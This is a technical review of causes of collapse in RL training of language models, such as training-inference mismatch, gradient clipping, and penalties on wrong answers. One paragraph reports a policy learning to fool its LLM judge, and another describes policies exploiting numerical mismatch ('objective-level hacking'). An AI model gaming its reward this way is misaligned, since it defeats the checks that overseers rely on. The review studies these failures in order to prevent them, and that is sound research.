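The mismatch changes during a run even though the number format and the software stay the same. Before their runs collapsed, Qi and colleagues saw it grow until some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, regard this growth as a problem of optimization. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems at a learning rate of 1e-6. They used each batch for only one update, which ruled out outdated samples, another source of extreme ratios. Around step 300, accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose sharply. At a learning rate of 1e-7, the mismatch stayed low. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors affect the output more.

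Their derivation for plain gradient steps suggests that smaller steps should help. Progress per step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, but the damage from noise is proportional to its square. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of ten therefore slows progress tenfold but reduces the damage a hundredfold.

A low rate from the start wastes the early steps, when training is still healthy, so Zhang and colleagues lower it during the run. They use the length of the answers as a warning. In both models they trained, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They also prove a limit on the gradient error:

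‖computed gradient − intended gradient‖ ≤ 2BΔT²

T is the answer length, Δ is the largest mismatch on any token, and B is the largest gradient of a token's log-probability. If answers grow from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, the limit on the error rises about twelvefold, though the actual error may grow much less.

Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. On the 4B model, whose answers lengthened near step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, while an interval of 250 only delayed the collapse. On an 8B model, whose answers lengthened near step 90, an interval of 160 steps worked best. They therefore recommend an interval 1.8 times the step at which answers lengthen, but results from two models are little evidence for such a precise rule.

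Zhang and colleagues also tried FP16 at the original learning rate. The run collapsed much as it had in BF16, and the same schedule stabilised it, so FP16 does not always prevent collapse. Mismatch may still be harmful, because FP16 reduces it without eliminating it, and smaller steps may limit the damage.

### Objective-level hacking

A second account of the growth concerns the credit that each token receives. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, argue that mismatch adds an unintended term to the quantity that training maximises. If J is the intended objective and J′ the actual one, then approximately:

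J′ = J + Σ Cov(X, 1/k)

X is a token's contribution to the objective, which depends on its advantage and importance ratio. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The policy can raise J′ by increasing the covariance between a token's contribution and the sampling software's error, without solving any more problems. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the program that scores the answers works correctly.

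They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Under GRPO, the mismatch grew steadily. TIS slowed the growth but didn't stop it. Tighter clipping of single tokens, normally a safety measure, made the mismatch grow faster. With GSPO, which clips whole answers, the mismatch didn't grow abnormally.

For a direct test, they used the stable GSPO runs as a baseline and multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch began to grow, faster with larger multipliers, and performance declined. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made the mismatch grow. Random weights with an average of 1 did not make it grow. This fits the formula, because such weights have no systematic link to a token's contribution.

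This is good evidence that a consistent bias in token weights can enlarge the mismatch, and the effect of a 20% change is striking. But the test doesn't show that ordinary rounding produces a bias of this kind and size. Overweighting rare tokens also changes what the policy learns, so performance could have declined without any mismatch.

Dong and colleagues found the same but much weaker effects in a dense model, which has no router. Over the same number of steps, their measure of mismatch rose by 2% in a dense 7B model and by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model.

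### Runs with no mismatch at all

If training causes the collapse and mismatch is only a symptom, a run in which both programs compute identical probabilities should still collapse at the same learning rate. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes this test. It introduces VeXact, a sampling program that uses the same routines as the training software and always adds numbers in the same order, so the probabilities match to the last bit.

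The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method that uses each batch once. With vLLM as the sampling software, the reward rose to 0.574, began to fall after step 280 and ended at 0.255. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, while with standard vLLM it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. Training with VeXact was also stable with two further random seeds and in GRPO runs on a Llama model.

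Training remained stable without the mismatch, even though the policy still changed and the learning rate was the same. The mismatch was therefore necessary for the collapse in these settings.

The GRPO runs also show why the usual warning signs can fail to reveal the problem. The training software usually recomputes the probabilities of the sampled tokens and uses them as the denominator of the importance ratio, so every ratio equals 1 on the first update of a batch, however much the two programs' probabilities differ. For the first 700 steps, the KL divergence between successive policies looked almost the same as with VeXact, although the reward was already falling.

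Using the sampling software's own probabilities in the denominator didn't prevent the decline either, and the reward fell to about 0.4. The ratio was now correct, but the optimizer was still improving π instead of μ. In a separate test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage after an update, whereas all moved in the right direction with VeXact. The best correction, which capped token ratios and rejected answers with a large total mismatch, came close to VeXact's reward.

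Nazemi and colleagues traced a similar collapse to TorchInductor, a compiler that rewrites a model's operations to run faster. They trained the same 1.5B model on the same 1,460 problems as Qi and colleagues. In BF16, the reward collapsed only when vLLM used TorchInductor. Turning off the compiler's optimizations prevented the collapse and lengthened each training step by less than 2%. The result was the same for Qwen3-1.7B and for every vLLM version tested, from 0.12 to 0.17. BF16 alone was not enough to cause collapse, and FP16 may have helped Qi and colleagues mainly by making the policy less sensitive to whatever the compiler changed.

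With the optimizations off, Nazemi and colleagues could raise the learning rate from 1e-6 to 8e-6 and the model learned faster, although AdamW had failed on household tasks at similar rates. This suggests that a rate of 1e-6 is not inherently too high for reinforcement learning on mathematics. The results fit better with a combined explanation, in which mismatch biases the updates and large steps let the bias accumulate, so removing the mismatch or taking smaller steps can keep a run stable.

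None of these teams has tested VeXact in Zhang and colleagues' setting, with Qwen3-4B-Base at a constant learning rate of 1e-6. If a run with VeXact also collapsed near step 300, the cause in that setting would be the optimization. Researchers could also investigate why the mismatch grows by taking policies already trained with VeXact and scoring their answers with ordinary sampling software at several points in training. If the mismatch rose over time, successful learning would be enough to make a policy more sensitive to rounding, but if it stayed flat, the biased gradient would be the more likely cause.

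### MiniMax-M1's output layer and AdamW settings

Mismatch can also prevent a policy from learning at all. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on the large reasoning model of that name, describes a run in which the reward did not rise. The developers compared the sampling and training programs layer by layer and found the main source of error in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. Activations in that layer were unusually large. When the developers computed it in FP32, the correlation between the two programs' probabilities rose from roughly 0.9 to 0.99 and stayed there, and the reward began to increase.

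The fix addresses only a fault in one layer. The developers had not seen the problem in smaller dense models with standard attention. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an FP32 output layer failed to prevent collapse.

*MiniMax-M1* also warns about AdamW's defaults. Most gradients in its training were smaller than 1e-14. With AdamW's constant ε at its default of 1e-8, a weight whose gradients are steadily 1e-14 moves by only

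1e-14 / (1e-14 + 1e-8) ≈ 0.000001

of a full step. The developers lowered ε to 1e-15, which raises this to about 0.91. They also reduced β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95, because successive gradients were only weakly correlated, so that the average of squared gradients covers about 20 steps instead of about 1,000. The report says that unsuitable values can keep training from converging, but it gives no comparison that changes one setting at a time.

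The same figures suggest a problem for FP16. The gradients ranged from 1e-18 to 1e-5, a span of thirteen orders of magnitude. FP16 covers about twelve, even counting its smallest and least precise numbers, so no single loss multiplier could bring every gradient into its range.

### Mixture-of-experts models in 2026

Rounding errors are more serious in mixture-of-experts models because they can change the routing. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny error can send a token to a different expert, and all later layers then receive different inputs. Yu and colleagues found that rounding explained the many small disagreements between the sampling and training software in these models, while differences in routing greatly increased the number of extreme ones.

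One common remedy is routing replay, in which the sampling software records which experts it used for every token and the training software uses the same ones. In *Relax* (2026), a description of a training system, replay reduced the mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%. However, the reward followed the same path with and without replay, so even the original mismatch was tolerable in those runs.

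With replay, the recorded choices become outdated as the router learns. *PR2* (2026) adds a small predictor to each router to estimate how the router's choices will change over the next few updates. The sampling software uses the predicted experts and the training software replays them, so both programs use the same experts, and those about to become active already receive gradients.

Other developers try to make the training and sampling software compute the same results. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, DeepSeek-V4 uses routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, with extra optimizations to recover some of the lost speed. These routines remove one source of mismatch for any kind of model, but the probabilities match exactly only if the training and sampling software also use the same implementation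 of each operation.

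## Bounding the gradient to test for a cause

Several of the earlier collapses stopped when the training steps became smaller. To test whether a collapse requires large steps, an experimenter can repeat the run with the same reward but limit the size of the gradients or updates, then see whether the collapse disappears, comes later or happens as before. The result is easy to misread because gradient clipping, the usual limit, does not determine the size of AdamW's or Muon's steps, and because limiting the gradient can also suppress a collapse that began in the reward.

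### Four kinds of limit

Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient g of the whole model when its norm exceeds a limit c:

clipped g = g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Norm clipping limits the gradient's size without changing its direction. The norm covers all parameters, so an extreme gradient in one layer also shrinks the gradients of every other layer for that step. *GradientStabilizer* (2025) credits the method to Pascanu and colleagues (2013). Clipping happens before the optimizer update, so AdamW's running averages contain only clipped gradients, as the equations in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) show.

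Ratio clipping is part of the loss and acts on individual tokens or answers. It removes the clipped ones from the reward gradient, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that it leaves the gradient of the KL penalty unchanged. The combined gradient of the remaining tokens or answers can still have any size.

A cap on the update acts after the optimizer and limits how much the weights change. The last option is to discard an unusually large gradient. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a medical language model, gives a rule for this, though not for reinforcement learning. The software skips a step when the gradient norm exceeds 1.2 times the average of the last 100 norms plus 0.1, but never skips two steps in a row.

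| Method | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | The gradient's norm | The step length under AdamW and Muon |
| Ratio clipping | The influence of single tokens or answers | The size of the remaining gradient |
| Update cap | The change in the weights | The change in the policy's answers |
| Discarding | Gradients that fail a test | Every gradient that passes |

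### What clipping does to the step

Under plain SGD, each step moves the weights by η times the clipped gradient, so clipping directly limits the step to a length of at most ηc.

AdamW is different. Suppose that clipping multiplies every gradient in a run by the same factor φ. With the small constant ε in the divisor, the step is then proportional to:

φm / (√(φ²v) + ε) = m / (√v + ε/φ)

If ε is negligible, φ cancels out, as the reward scale does in the proof by Fontana and colleagues. Muon's update doesn't change either, because φ affects only the singular values, which Muon discards. So if every gradient in a run exceeds the limit, halving the limit changes nothing under either optimizer, but it halves SGD's steps.

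ε can matter when gradients are as small as they are in RLVR. Mukherjee and colleagues found typical values of √v between 1e-7 and 1e-6. If clipping made such gradients a hundred times smaller, ε/φ would be 1e-6, which has the same effect as raising ε a hundredfold from its default of 1e-8. The step would fall from 91–99% of the length it would have with ε at zero to 9–50%. In that case, tightening the clipping limit would have the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

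AdamW also has a limit of its own. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, whatever the gradients are:

|m|/√v ≤ (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the right side is 7.3, so no weight can move more than 7.3 times the learning rate in one step (apart from weight decay and the first steps of a run). With β₂ = 0.95, the bound is 1.2 times the learning rate. The bound does not depend on the clipping limit.

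### Spikes and slow growth

Clipping does affect AdamW when it shrinks some gradients more than others. In the earlier example, one gradient of 100 followed a long series of 1s and raised m to 10.9. With β₂ = 0.999, the step grew to 3.3 times its usual length. With β₂ = 0.95, √v rises to √(0.95 + 0.05 × 10,000) = 22.4, so the step shrinks to 10.9/22.4 = 0.49 times its usual length. If clipping first reduces the spike to 1, the step keeps its usual length in both cases.

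Clipping therefore makes the step about three times shorter with β₂ = 0.999 and twice as long with β₂ = 0.95. But most of the movement comes later, because the spike stays in the momentum. Over the following steps, an unclipped spike moves the weight as far as about 30 ordinary steps with β₂ = 0.999 and about 6 with β₂ = 0.95, while a spike clipped to 1 moves it only as far as one ordinary step.

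*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that without clipping, one bad batch with a gradient 100 times the usual size destroys the model in one step. That may happen under SGD, but under AdamW a single spike in this example, however large, can lengthen the step by at most a factor of 3.3. The factor rises to about 13 when ordinary gradients are mostly noise, because ordinary steps are then only about 0.23 times the learning rate, while the spike's step is about 3.0 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the spike's step is 3 millionths, while AdamW's failures on household tasks came from many steps of 1 to 2 millionths. Serious damage from one spike would more plausibly build up over the next few dozen steps.

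Slow gradient growth also makes AdamW's updates larger. If gradients double over 100 steps, the updates become about 1.8 times as large with β₂ = 0.999, because √v takes roughly a thousand steps to catch up. With β₂ = 0.95, they grow by only 6%. A fixed clipping limit prevents this growth once the gradients reach the limit.

A gradient spike can reverse Muon's steps, although it cannot lengthen them. Suppose the gradient along one singular direction has long been −1. With β = 0.95, a common setting, the momentum along it settles at −20. One gradient of +100 changes the momentum to −19 + 100 = 81, and Muon then takes full-sized steps the wrong way until the momentum becomes negative again 32 updates later. If clipping reduces the spike to +1, the momentum only changes to −18 and the step direction stays correct.

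All of this assumes that the limit takes effect. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) lists a typical setting, a clipping limit of 1.0 with AdamW at a learning rate of 1e-6. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, gradients of 1e-7 to 1e-6 per weight give a norm of only about 0.004 to 0.04, so a gradient would have to be at least 25 times its usual size before a limit of 1.0 clipped it. A report that a run collapsed despite gradient clipping is therefore of little use unless it also gives the share of steps on which clipping was active.

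### Discarding gradients by the output layer's norm

Sampling often takes more than 80% of the computing time in RLVR, so using each batch of answers for several updates would save a lot of time, but it also tends to end in collapse. In *When to Stop Reusing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of when to stop. They used GRPO with a learning rate of 1e-6 to train six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained all six on mathematics, and two of them also on ALFWorld, WebShop and questions that require a search engine.

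Runs that reused each batch learned faster at first and then deteriorated badly. As the decline began, the output layer's weights suddenly began changing much faster, while the attention and feed-forward layers remained stable. Runs with one update per batch showed no such surge, even by the end of training. The surge was therefore caused by reuse rather than by a large number of updates alone.

Miao and colleagues offer two theorems to explain the pattern. The first compares the gradients that one token produces in the output layer and in any weight matrix further inside the model:

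‖G(inner)‖² / ‖G(output)‖² ≤ C / (1 − π)²

Here π is the token's probability under the current policy. The constant C depends on the model, and its median was below 0.1 in all ten models measured. For a rare token, the bound's denominator is close to 1, so an inner matrix typically receives less than a tenth of the output layer's squared gradient. Rare tokens also have the importance ratios most likely to explode, because those ratios divide by a tiny probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the bound is a hundred times looser and constrains the gradient little.

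The second theorem concerns a whole batch. It measures the shift from the policy that sampled the answers by χ², the average squared importance ratio minus 1:

χ² ≥ ‖G(output)‖² / c − 1

The constant c is the largest squared gradient that any single token in the batch would produce at a ratio of 1. A sufficiently large gradient in the output layer therefore proves that the policy has shifted, though a small gradient doesn't rule out a shift.

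The bound is also very loose. The batch gradient is an average over tokens, so it is normally far smaller than the gradient of the most extreme token. If a single token in a batch of 100,000 has an exploding ratio, that ratio must reach about 100,000 before the right side of the bound rises above zero. Miao and colleagues call a surge in the gradient a mathematically certified sign of a catastrophic shift, but the theorem guarantees a shift only when the gradient is enormous, not when it merely rises above recent values, which is what their method detects.

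The experimental evidence for the signal is better. When Qwen2.5-7B began to collapse, the output layer's gradient norm spiked, but the KL divergence, the share of clipped tokens and the norm of the whole gradient did not clearly spike. The whole gradient includes the output layer, so that layer must have made up only a small part of it even during the spike. Ordinary gradient clipping depends only on the whole norm and could easily have left this gradient unclipped.

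The method is called Dynamic Gradient Gating. It compares the latest change in the output layer's squared gradient norm, Δg, with the mean μ and standard deviation s of the previous 20 changes:

z = (Δg − μ) / s

If z exceeds a threshold of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, the software discards the gradient before it reaches Adam and draws a fresh batch. It always applies the first update on each batch and uses each batch for at most four updates. The table shows the factors by which this method reduced the rollouts and time needed to reach the final performance of single-use GRPO.

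| Task | Qwen3-4B, rollouts | Qwen3-4B, time | Qwen2.5-7B, rollouts | Qwen2.5-7B, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.64 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 1.37 |
| ALFWorld | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.17 | 1.90 |
| WebShop | 2.00 | 1.31 | 2.88 | 1.81 |
| Search questions | 2.24 | 1.82 | 2.19 | 1.64 |

None of these runs collapsed, and they ended slightly above the single-use runs. Miao and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds for both models, but only on MATH-500.

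The thresholds are low enough that the changes could often exceed them by chance. If the changes followed a normal distribution, 31% would exceed 0.5, and each batch would be used for about 2.5 updates on average. Much of the benefit could therefore come from reusing each batch less, regardless of the gradient. Miao and colleagues partly address this by testing fixed counts of one, two, three and four updates per batch. All four did worse than the adaptive rule, so the timing of the stops seems to matter.

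The experiment still doesn't show that the discarded gradients caused the collapse, because the method both discards a gradient and stops using an outdated batch. To separate these effects, one run could discard the gradient and continue with the same batch, and another could apply the gradient and then draw a new batch. A third run could stop at random moments, as often as the method does.

### Fixed step lengths in simulated auctions

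Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, limited the update itself. Their policies were tiny networks, not language models, that bid in simulated advertising auctions, five per episode, against an opponent who always bid 5. Lower bids lose and earn nothing, while much higher bids win but waste money, so the best bids are just above 5. There, a small update can push the policy into losing every auction. Its returns are then all zero, and REINFORCE without a baseline has no gradient to recover with.

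The initial bids averaged 10, so that every policy started on the winning side. Kumar and colleagues then replaced SGD's fixed learning rate with one that depends on the gradient g:

α = √( ε / (‖g‖² + 10⁻¹²) )

In this formula, ε sets the step size and is unrelated to AdamW's constant. The weights move by α‖g‖, which is at most √ε. The table shows how many runs ended with high reward, defined as an average of at least 5 out of 25 over the last 100 rounds. Each cell covers three settings with three seeds each. The runs with a fixed learning rate lasted 500 rounds and the others 1,000.

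| Algorithm | Fixed learning rate | Limited step |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Actor-critic | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The result for REINFORCE is clear, and the reward was the same throughout. But the rule lengthens small steps as well as capping large ones, because every step has a length of about √ε unless the gradient is almost zero. The longer steps may have helped a policy that rarely won to learn more from each win. Testing a rule that only shortens steps would show how much of the improvement came from the cap.

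The actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses its predictions to update the policy. Two of its nine runs with limited steps learned and then collapsed, both at the largest step size. Kumar and colleagues also replaced the output activation function with a smoother one and tried three larger step sizes. All three runs at the smallest of these were still improving at the end. Two of the three runs collapsed at the middle size, and all three collapsed at the largest.

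To find out why, they examined the critic shortly before a collapse. With two auctions left, a bid just below the threshold was actually worth about 10 and a bid just above it about 15. The critic's predictions implied values of about 0 and −5, so the policy was learning to bid below the threshold and lose the auction. Shorter steps in that direction would still take its bids below the threshold. However, this diagnosis comes from one state in one run with a fixed learning rate, and nobody examined the critic in a run with limited steps. GRPO has no critic, so this failure is more relevant to PPO.

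Kumar and colleagues also ran the actor-critic method with Adam. As with SGD, collapses became more frequent at higher learning rates, and all three runs with each optimizer collapsed at the highest rate. The learning rates were not matched for step size, so these results cannot show which optimizer is more prone to collapse.

### When the collapse disappears

If limiting the size of the gradient prevents the collapse, then the collapse needed large updates. The test doesn't show why the updates were large, since a high learning rate, an extreme importance ratio or a faulty reward can each produce them.

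Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which the fault was in the scoring. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, and a model three times as large judged its answers against the correct ones. The policy learned to fool the judge. As it did so, the gradient norm rose and the true accuracy collapsed. The researchers then subtracted a penalty on the gradient norm from the objective:

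maximise E[R] − γ‖∇J‖²

R is the judge's score, J is the expected score and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty added and the judge unchanged, the policy no longer learned to cheat, and its true accuracy improved. Someone who knew only that controlling the gradient had stopped the collapse might have blamed the optimizer. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a policy which exploits errors in a reward is often at a sharp peak, where a slight change in the answers sharply lowers the reward, and that the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. Unlike clipping, the penalty changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

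Results from ratio clipping call for similar caution. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports a run without clipping in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. Clipping would have made the updates smaller, but it would also have changed which tokens the policy learned from. In *CPGD* (2025), only about 1% of ratios reached the clipping limit, yet training went very differently with and without clipping, which suggests that a few extreme tokens mattered more than the general step size.

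A strict limit can also prevent collapse by preventing learning. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that with outdated samples, tight ratio clipping was stable but discarded much of the useful signal, while loose clipping led to fast progress and then collapse. The test is therefore informative only if the limited run reaches at least the reward the original run had before it collapsed.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* describes a good way to rule out earlier causes. Two training runs continued from a checkpoint at step 600, when uniform ratio clipping had begun to affect many answers. One run kept uniform clipping, and the other used limits that adapt to each group of answers. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts declined in the first run and held up in the second. Both runs started from the same weights, so nothing that happened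 before step 600 can explain the difference.

### When it comes later or persists

Limiting the gradient often only delays a collapse. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, reports that gradient norms rose gradually in the largest models before training failed, while smaller models remained stable. Clipping the norm at 0.05 to 0.1 delayed the failure considerably but didn't prevent it. A stronger KL penalty also delayed it, but the team rejected this remedy because it slowed learning.

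A delay measured in steps proves little, because a policy that moves half as fast should take twice as long to reach the same bad region. The two runs should be compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the original run collapses at step 300 with a KL divergence of 0.05, and the limited run collapses at step 600. If the limited run's KL divergence at collapse is also about 0.05, the limit only slowed the policy down. If it is 0.2, the policy has moved well past the point where the original run failed, and the size of the updates probably mattered. *INTELLECT-2* does not report this comparison.

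In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward collapsed when the developers used PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, and stayed stable for 1,200 steps without it. They suspected a single faulty routine. If tighter clipping had delayed the collapse, they could have mistaken a fault in the compiled code for an optimization problem.

If reward collapses at the same KL divergence despite much smaller updates, the problem is more likely their direction than their size. This suggests a fault in the reward or the loss, including anything that biases the gradient, such as a bad critic or training-inference mismatch. Before drawing this conclusion, the experimenter has to confirm that the updates shrank by measuring the change in the weights, because a lower gradient norm doesn't guarantee smaller updates with AdamW or Muon.

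No published study appears to have applied this test to AdamW and Muon on the same collapsing task. Gradient clipping would be a poor way to run it, because clipping filters spikes differently under each optimizer and doesn't fix the step length for either. Capping the update would work for AdamW. Muon's updates to a given matrix all have nearly the same length, so capping them has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The test then becomes a comparison at matched update RMS, like the one Ruan and colleagues ran on household tasks.

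## Penalised answers and outdated samples

Some updates harm the policy however small they are, because they move it in the wrong direction. GRPO's loss can produce such updates even when the program scores every answer correctly. One possible source is the penalty on wrong answers, which lowers the probability of all their tokens, including the good ones. Another is repeatedly training on answers that a much older version of the policy wrote.

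### How a penalty reaches correct answers

Deng, Li and colleagues show two search-agent answers to the question of who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. After nearly identical searches, one gave the correct name, "North Queensland Cowboys", while the other gave only "North Queensland" and was marked wrong.

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose that the policy starts its answer with "North Queensland" 60% of the time and with "Brisbane", the losing finalist, 40% of the time. After "North Queensland", it adds "Cowboys" half the time. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. One gradient step of size 1 on the logits, penalising only the wrong answer, has these effects:

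- The odds of "North Queensland" fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^(−0.8) = 0.67, so its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40.
- The odds of adding "Cowboys" rise from 1 to e = 2.72, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73.
- The probability of the correct answer becomes 0.40 × 0.73 = 0.29.

The policy now completes the name more often, but the correct answer is slightly less likely than before. "Brisbane" has risen to 60% without earning any reward. If the two answers had also shared a search query with a probability of 0.6, the correct answer would have dropped from 0.18 to 0.12. Responses from real search agents share much longer openings than this.

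GRPO also rewards the correct answers, which raises the probability of tokens they share with the wrong ones. In the earlier group of eight, the two correct answers each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones each had −0.58. If all eight share an opening, the effects on it cancel. But if only one correct answer shares the opening with the six wrong ones, the total is 1.732 − 6 × 0.577 = −1.73, and the opening becomes less likely.

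The answers don't have to match word for word. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, analysed how answers influence each other through the output layer. In their analysis, a penalty on one token changes the log-probability of a token in a correct answer roughly in proportion to:

−|A| ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ ⟨e⁺ − π⁺, e⁻ − π⁻⟩

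A is the wrong answer's advantage, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The vectors h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's internal states just before the two tokens. The vectors e⁺ and e⁻ mark which tokens it chose, and π⁺ and π⁻ are its predicted probabilities. The harm is greatest when the contexts are similar and the tokens are the same.

The harm from a penalty also depends on how likely the token is. If both answers chose the same one of two options, with probability p, the last factor is 2(1 − p)². This is 0.02 for p = 0.9 and 1.62 for p = 0.1, so a penalty does 81 times as much harm at the lower probability. The effect of a reward on a shared token grows by the same factor, so a low probability amplifies whichever effect is stronger.

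### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues introduced the term lazy likelihood displacement for training that lowers the probability of a correct answer or barely raises it:

ln π_after(y⁺ | x) < ln π_before(y⁺ | x) + ε

Here y⁺ is a correct answer to question x, and ε is a small constant that is zero or positive.

They looked for this effect in three small models on mathematics problems, using the single-update test that Deng, Li and colleagues later applied to search agents. The update raised the probability of many correct answers very little and lowered that of some. When they repeated it with all negative advantages set to zero, many of the gains were several times larger, so the penalties had been limiting those gains.

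Next, they removed the penalty from only the tokens they had identified as harmful, and the correct answers did better on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less, so the benefit did not come simply from penalising fewer tokens.

Penalties are still useful overall. In full training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, dropping all of them lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%, while dropping only the harmful ones raised it to 41.9%. These differences are small, since one more correct answer on AIME adds about 0.7 points to the average. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also recommends weakening selected penalties instead of ignoring wrong answers. GRPO improved the average score of every model in these experiments, so displacement does not always lead to collapse.

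### Collapse in search agents

Deng, Li and colleagues argue that displacement is much worse in search agents. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, where an answer may require facts from several documents. With plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps.

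They divide the decline described earlier into three phases: early stagnation, steady decay and acceleration. In the last phase, unlikely answers produce larger gradients, which make the correct answers even less likely. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, but the answers did not get longer and the number of searches hardly changed.

Two measurements suggest why searching makes the problem worse. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct answer's search. GRPO penalised these good searches because of mistakes that came later. The policy also assigned lower probabilities to its own tokens after each additional round of search results, which are text it didn't write.

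A fall in the probability of individual correct answers is not necessarily harmful. A policy that used to give one correct answer half the time might later give ten correct answers 8% of the time each. Each would be less likely than the original answer, but the policy would be right 80% of the time. Reward was still rising during steady decay, so some of the decline may have been harmless variety. Later, the policy began to write gibberish, which was clearly harmful.

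### Protecting the correct answers

The team's remedy is an extra term in the loss for tokens that have become less likely:

Δₖ = ln π_old(token k) − ln π(token k)

extra loss = λ × average of max(0, Δₖ)

The term applies only to answers with a zero or positive advantage, and only to turns whose total probability fell. In one set of runs, training collapsed around step 200 without the term and around step 220 with λ = 0.01. With λ = 0.2, it was still stable at step 500.

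The settings suggest that the term acts on only half of the updates. The software split each batch into two updates. If it went through each batch once, as is usual, no probability had changed before the first update, so every Δₖ was zero and the term had no effect. The term then protected answers only during the second update, and the first update had not trained on those answers. Its success therefore suggests that much of the damage spreads from one set of answers to another.

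The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

| Model | GRPO, best checkpoint before collapse | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 48.3 |

Applying the term less strongly to the final answer encouraged the base 3B model to search more than once, and its score reached 44.0%. These gains come from both the term and longer training. The term also raised the instruction-tuned 3B model's score under GSPO from 33.1% to 45.1%, so the benefit isn't limited to GRPO's token-level ratios.

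### Rival explanations for the same collapse

SimpleTIR, which presents another method for training agents that use tools, attributes the collapse to wrong answers with very low probability, which can produce enormous importance ratios. Deng, Li and colleagues reject both this account and training-inference mismatch, because neither explains why PPO is more stable.

This objection isn't decisive. PPO's value network can give a good search a different advantage from the bad answer that follows it, which fits the displacement account. But PPO learns more slowly, which could delay a collapse from any cause. The team sampled with vLLM and reports no run without mismatch, so mismatch may have contributed. Their theory also counts unlikely wrong answers among the conditions for displacement, so it partly overlaps with the SimpleTIR explanation.

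*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the remedies on the same data with the same search system. It counted a run as collapsed if its reward reached 98% of its peak and later stayed below 80% of the peak for five consecutive steps. SimpleTIR's filter discards attempts that contain a turn with neither a valid tool call nor a final answer.

| Model | Plain GRPO | SimpleTIR's filter | Deng, Li and colleagues' term |
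|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step 58 of 205 | Step 65 | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Step 292 of 410 | Step 310 | No usable model |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Step 40 of 205 | Step 54 | No collapse |

The filter delayed collapse only slightly, so the attempts it removes are probably not the main cause. The extra term prevented collapse on two models but stopped Qwen2.5-3B from learning. Deng, Li and colleagues had trained both versions of that model successfully, so the term may need tuning for each set-up.

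Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to an imbalance between penalties and rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B, about 44% of the penalised intermediate steps were probably correct, judging by the documents they retrieved. Penalties outweighed rewards for almost the whole run. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the imbalance may come from wrong answers having more tokens.

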